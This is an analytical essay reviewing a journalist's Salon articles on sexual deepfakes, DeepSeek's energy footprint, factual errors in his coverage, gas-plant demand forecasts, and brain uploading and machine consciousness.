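The last harm in Rozsa's article, raised by Lyu, was sexual deepfakes, which often depict a former partner and usually target women. Rozsa's prediction that ordinary people would become targets has held up best here. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X (formerly Twitter), produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, according to an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Many started from photographs of real women. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, requires American platforms to remove intimate images, including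 deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request if the person shown did not consent to them. The act doesn't cover political or defamatory fakes, so it would not have helped Rozsa.

### DeepSeek and electricity

Rozsa returned to AI through his climate reporting. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a chatbot that performed about as well as its American rivals and reportedly cost a fraction as much. On January 30, Salon published his article about the chatbot's environmental impact, *Is DeepSeek really better for the environment than ChatGPT and Gemini?*

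David Rolnick, a computer scientist at McGill University, told him nobody knew. The companies had released so little information that any figures were speculation, and Rolnick doubted the difference was large. A full comparison would have to include the electricity for training a model and answering queries, the water for cooling data centers, and the manufacture of chips and servers. Rolnick thought the amount of use mattered most, and that choosing between two chatbots mattered far less than deciding whether to use one at all.

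DeepSeek had reported that training its V3 model, on which the chatbot's R1 model was based, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the chips' maximum draw of 700 watts each, that is roughly 2 million kilowatt-hours, or about what 190 American homes use in a year. This estimate leaves out cooling and earlier experiments. OpenAI had released no similar figure for its current models, so Rolnick was right that a comparison was impossible.

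Later figures support his point about use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, and the company reported 2.5 billion prompts a day that summer. That comes to 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day. At that rate, answering ChatGPT prompts would use as much electricity in less than three days as DeepSeek's chips used in the whole training run.

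DeepSeek may not even use less electricity per question. R1 writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and every additional word uses energy. The day after Rozsa's article appeared, MIT Technology Review reported a small test in which a DeepSeek model used 87 percent more energy than a Meta model of the same size because its answers were much longer.

Rozsa was more hopeful than Rolnick. He wrote that policymakers and investors should acknowledge that AI could be developed "without a catastrophic carbon footprint". None of the experts he quoted said so, and the evidence was too thin to support it. Cheaper AI could also increase its use enough to cancel the savings. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had invoked it about DeepSeek that week. Rozsa didn't mention it in the article, although he did suggest reserving AI for tasks that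 need it, which would address the same problem.

Part of his optimism came from DeepSeek being an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own hardware. An executive at MediaTek had told the Associated Press that routine queries might therefore move from data centers to phones. MediaTek makes chips for phones, so it had an interest in that forecast. The full R1 model has 671 billion parameters and is far too big for a phone, although DeepSeek also released much smaller versions. Moving a query to a phone does not make its energy use disappear, either. (Rozsa also called the model "open source", which usually implies more than open weights. DeepSeek did not release its training data.)

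### Two factual errors

Rozsa incorrectly wrote in his first paragraph that Google and Meta had "reopened coal plants" to power AI. The statement resembles an October 2024 Washington Post report about Omaha, Nebraska, where both companies have large data centers. The local utility had promised to stop burning coal at its North Omaha plant in 2023, then postponed the change to 2026, partly because of fast-growing demand. The plant had never closed. An accurate account would have supported Rozsa's argument nearly as well, since burning coal for three extra years does the same damage regardless of who owns the plant.

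The second error came from Anthony Cohn, a professor at the University of Leeds, who said in a statement that DeepSeek's models were "still language only" and could not handle images, speech or video. That was true of V3 and R1, the models under discussion. But in 2024 DeepSeek had released models that could interpret images, and on January 27, three days before the article, it released Janus-Pro, which could both interpret and create them.

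Rozsa then suggested that the lack of images might explain DeepSeek's smaller footprint, but that can't explain why the model handled text more cheaply than its rivals. A better explanation is its design, known as a mixture of experts. V3 is divided into many specialized parts and activates only a few at a time, so it uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any given word.

### The case against new gas plants

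In the article, Julie McNamara of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental advocacy group, focused more on what DeepSeek's sudden arrival implied about forecasts of AI's electricity demand than on whether DeepSeek was clean. Utilities were using those forecasts to justify scores of new gas-fired power plants. She told Salon that if one company could change the estimates overnight, regulators should question the forecasts rigorously before approving anything.

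This argument is strong because a gas plant can run for 40 years, while a forecast of AI demand may be out of date within a year. If the demand doesn't come, customers may still have to pay for the plant, and its owner has a strong incentive to keep it running. McNamara expected electricity demand to rise for decades with or without data centers, and wanted long-term planning.

Rozsa wrote that the energy use of American data centers was expected to double or triple by 2028. That matches a December 2024 report by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimated that these data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, and would use between 325 and 580 by 2028. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of all electricity, and projected that they would use about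 945 by 2030. These totals include data centers that do not run AI.

The wide range of the American estimates helps McNamara's case. The low and high estimates differ by 255 terawatt-hours, more than American data centers used in all of 2023. But the range also helps a utility that worries about blackouts, because the high estimate might be correct. Her argument therefore gives regulators a stronger reason to demand evidence and flexible plans than to conclude that no new gas plant is necessary.

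### Consciousness and control

Rozsa's deepfake article and DeepSeek article focus on harms caused by people who forge videos or burn fossil fuels. Neither takes a position on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, or on whether humans could lose control of these systems. Other writers covered the larger dangers for Salon, in articles including Émile P. Torres's "Will a super AI kill us all? Maybe" and Troy Farah's "Where is the AI arms race leading us?"

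Rozsa came closest to the philosophical questions about AI in Salon's *Death seems “kind of arbitrary”* (December 16, 2024). It concerns Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University in Melbourne, who proposes preserving the brains of dying people so that someone might one day revive them. It is crucial to save the connectome, the complete map of a brain's connections, from which a computer might then recreate the mind.

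Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks such an upload would probably be conscious. He relies on functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The same theory would allow a sufficiently capable AI to be conscious, but Rozsa did not pursue the connection. AI comes up only when Luke Roelofs, a philosopher at New York University, lists it among the things that might be conscious one day.

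The article is better on personal identity. Jason Shepherd, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, objected that connections in the brain change constantly, so a scan would capture only one moment. Zeleznikow-Johnston replied that during surgery, doctors sometimes cool patients to about 18°C, which stops brain activity for up to an hour, and the patients wake with their long-term memories intact. Memories must therefore survive in the brain's structure even when its activity stops.

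That is a good answer to Shepherd, but not to the philosopher David Skrbina, who compared an upload to a clone with all of his memories. Skrbina said the clone might fool his family, but there would still be two conscious beings. The surgical cases cannot settle this, because each patient wakes up in the same brain.
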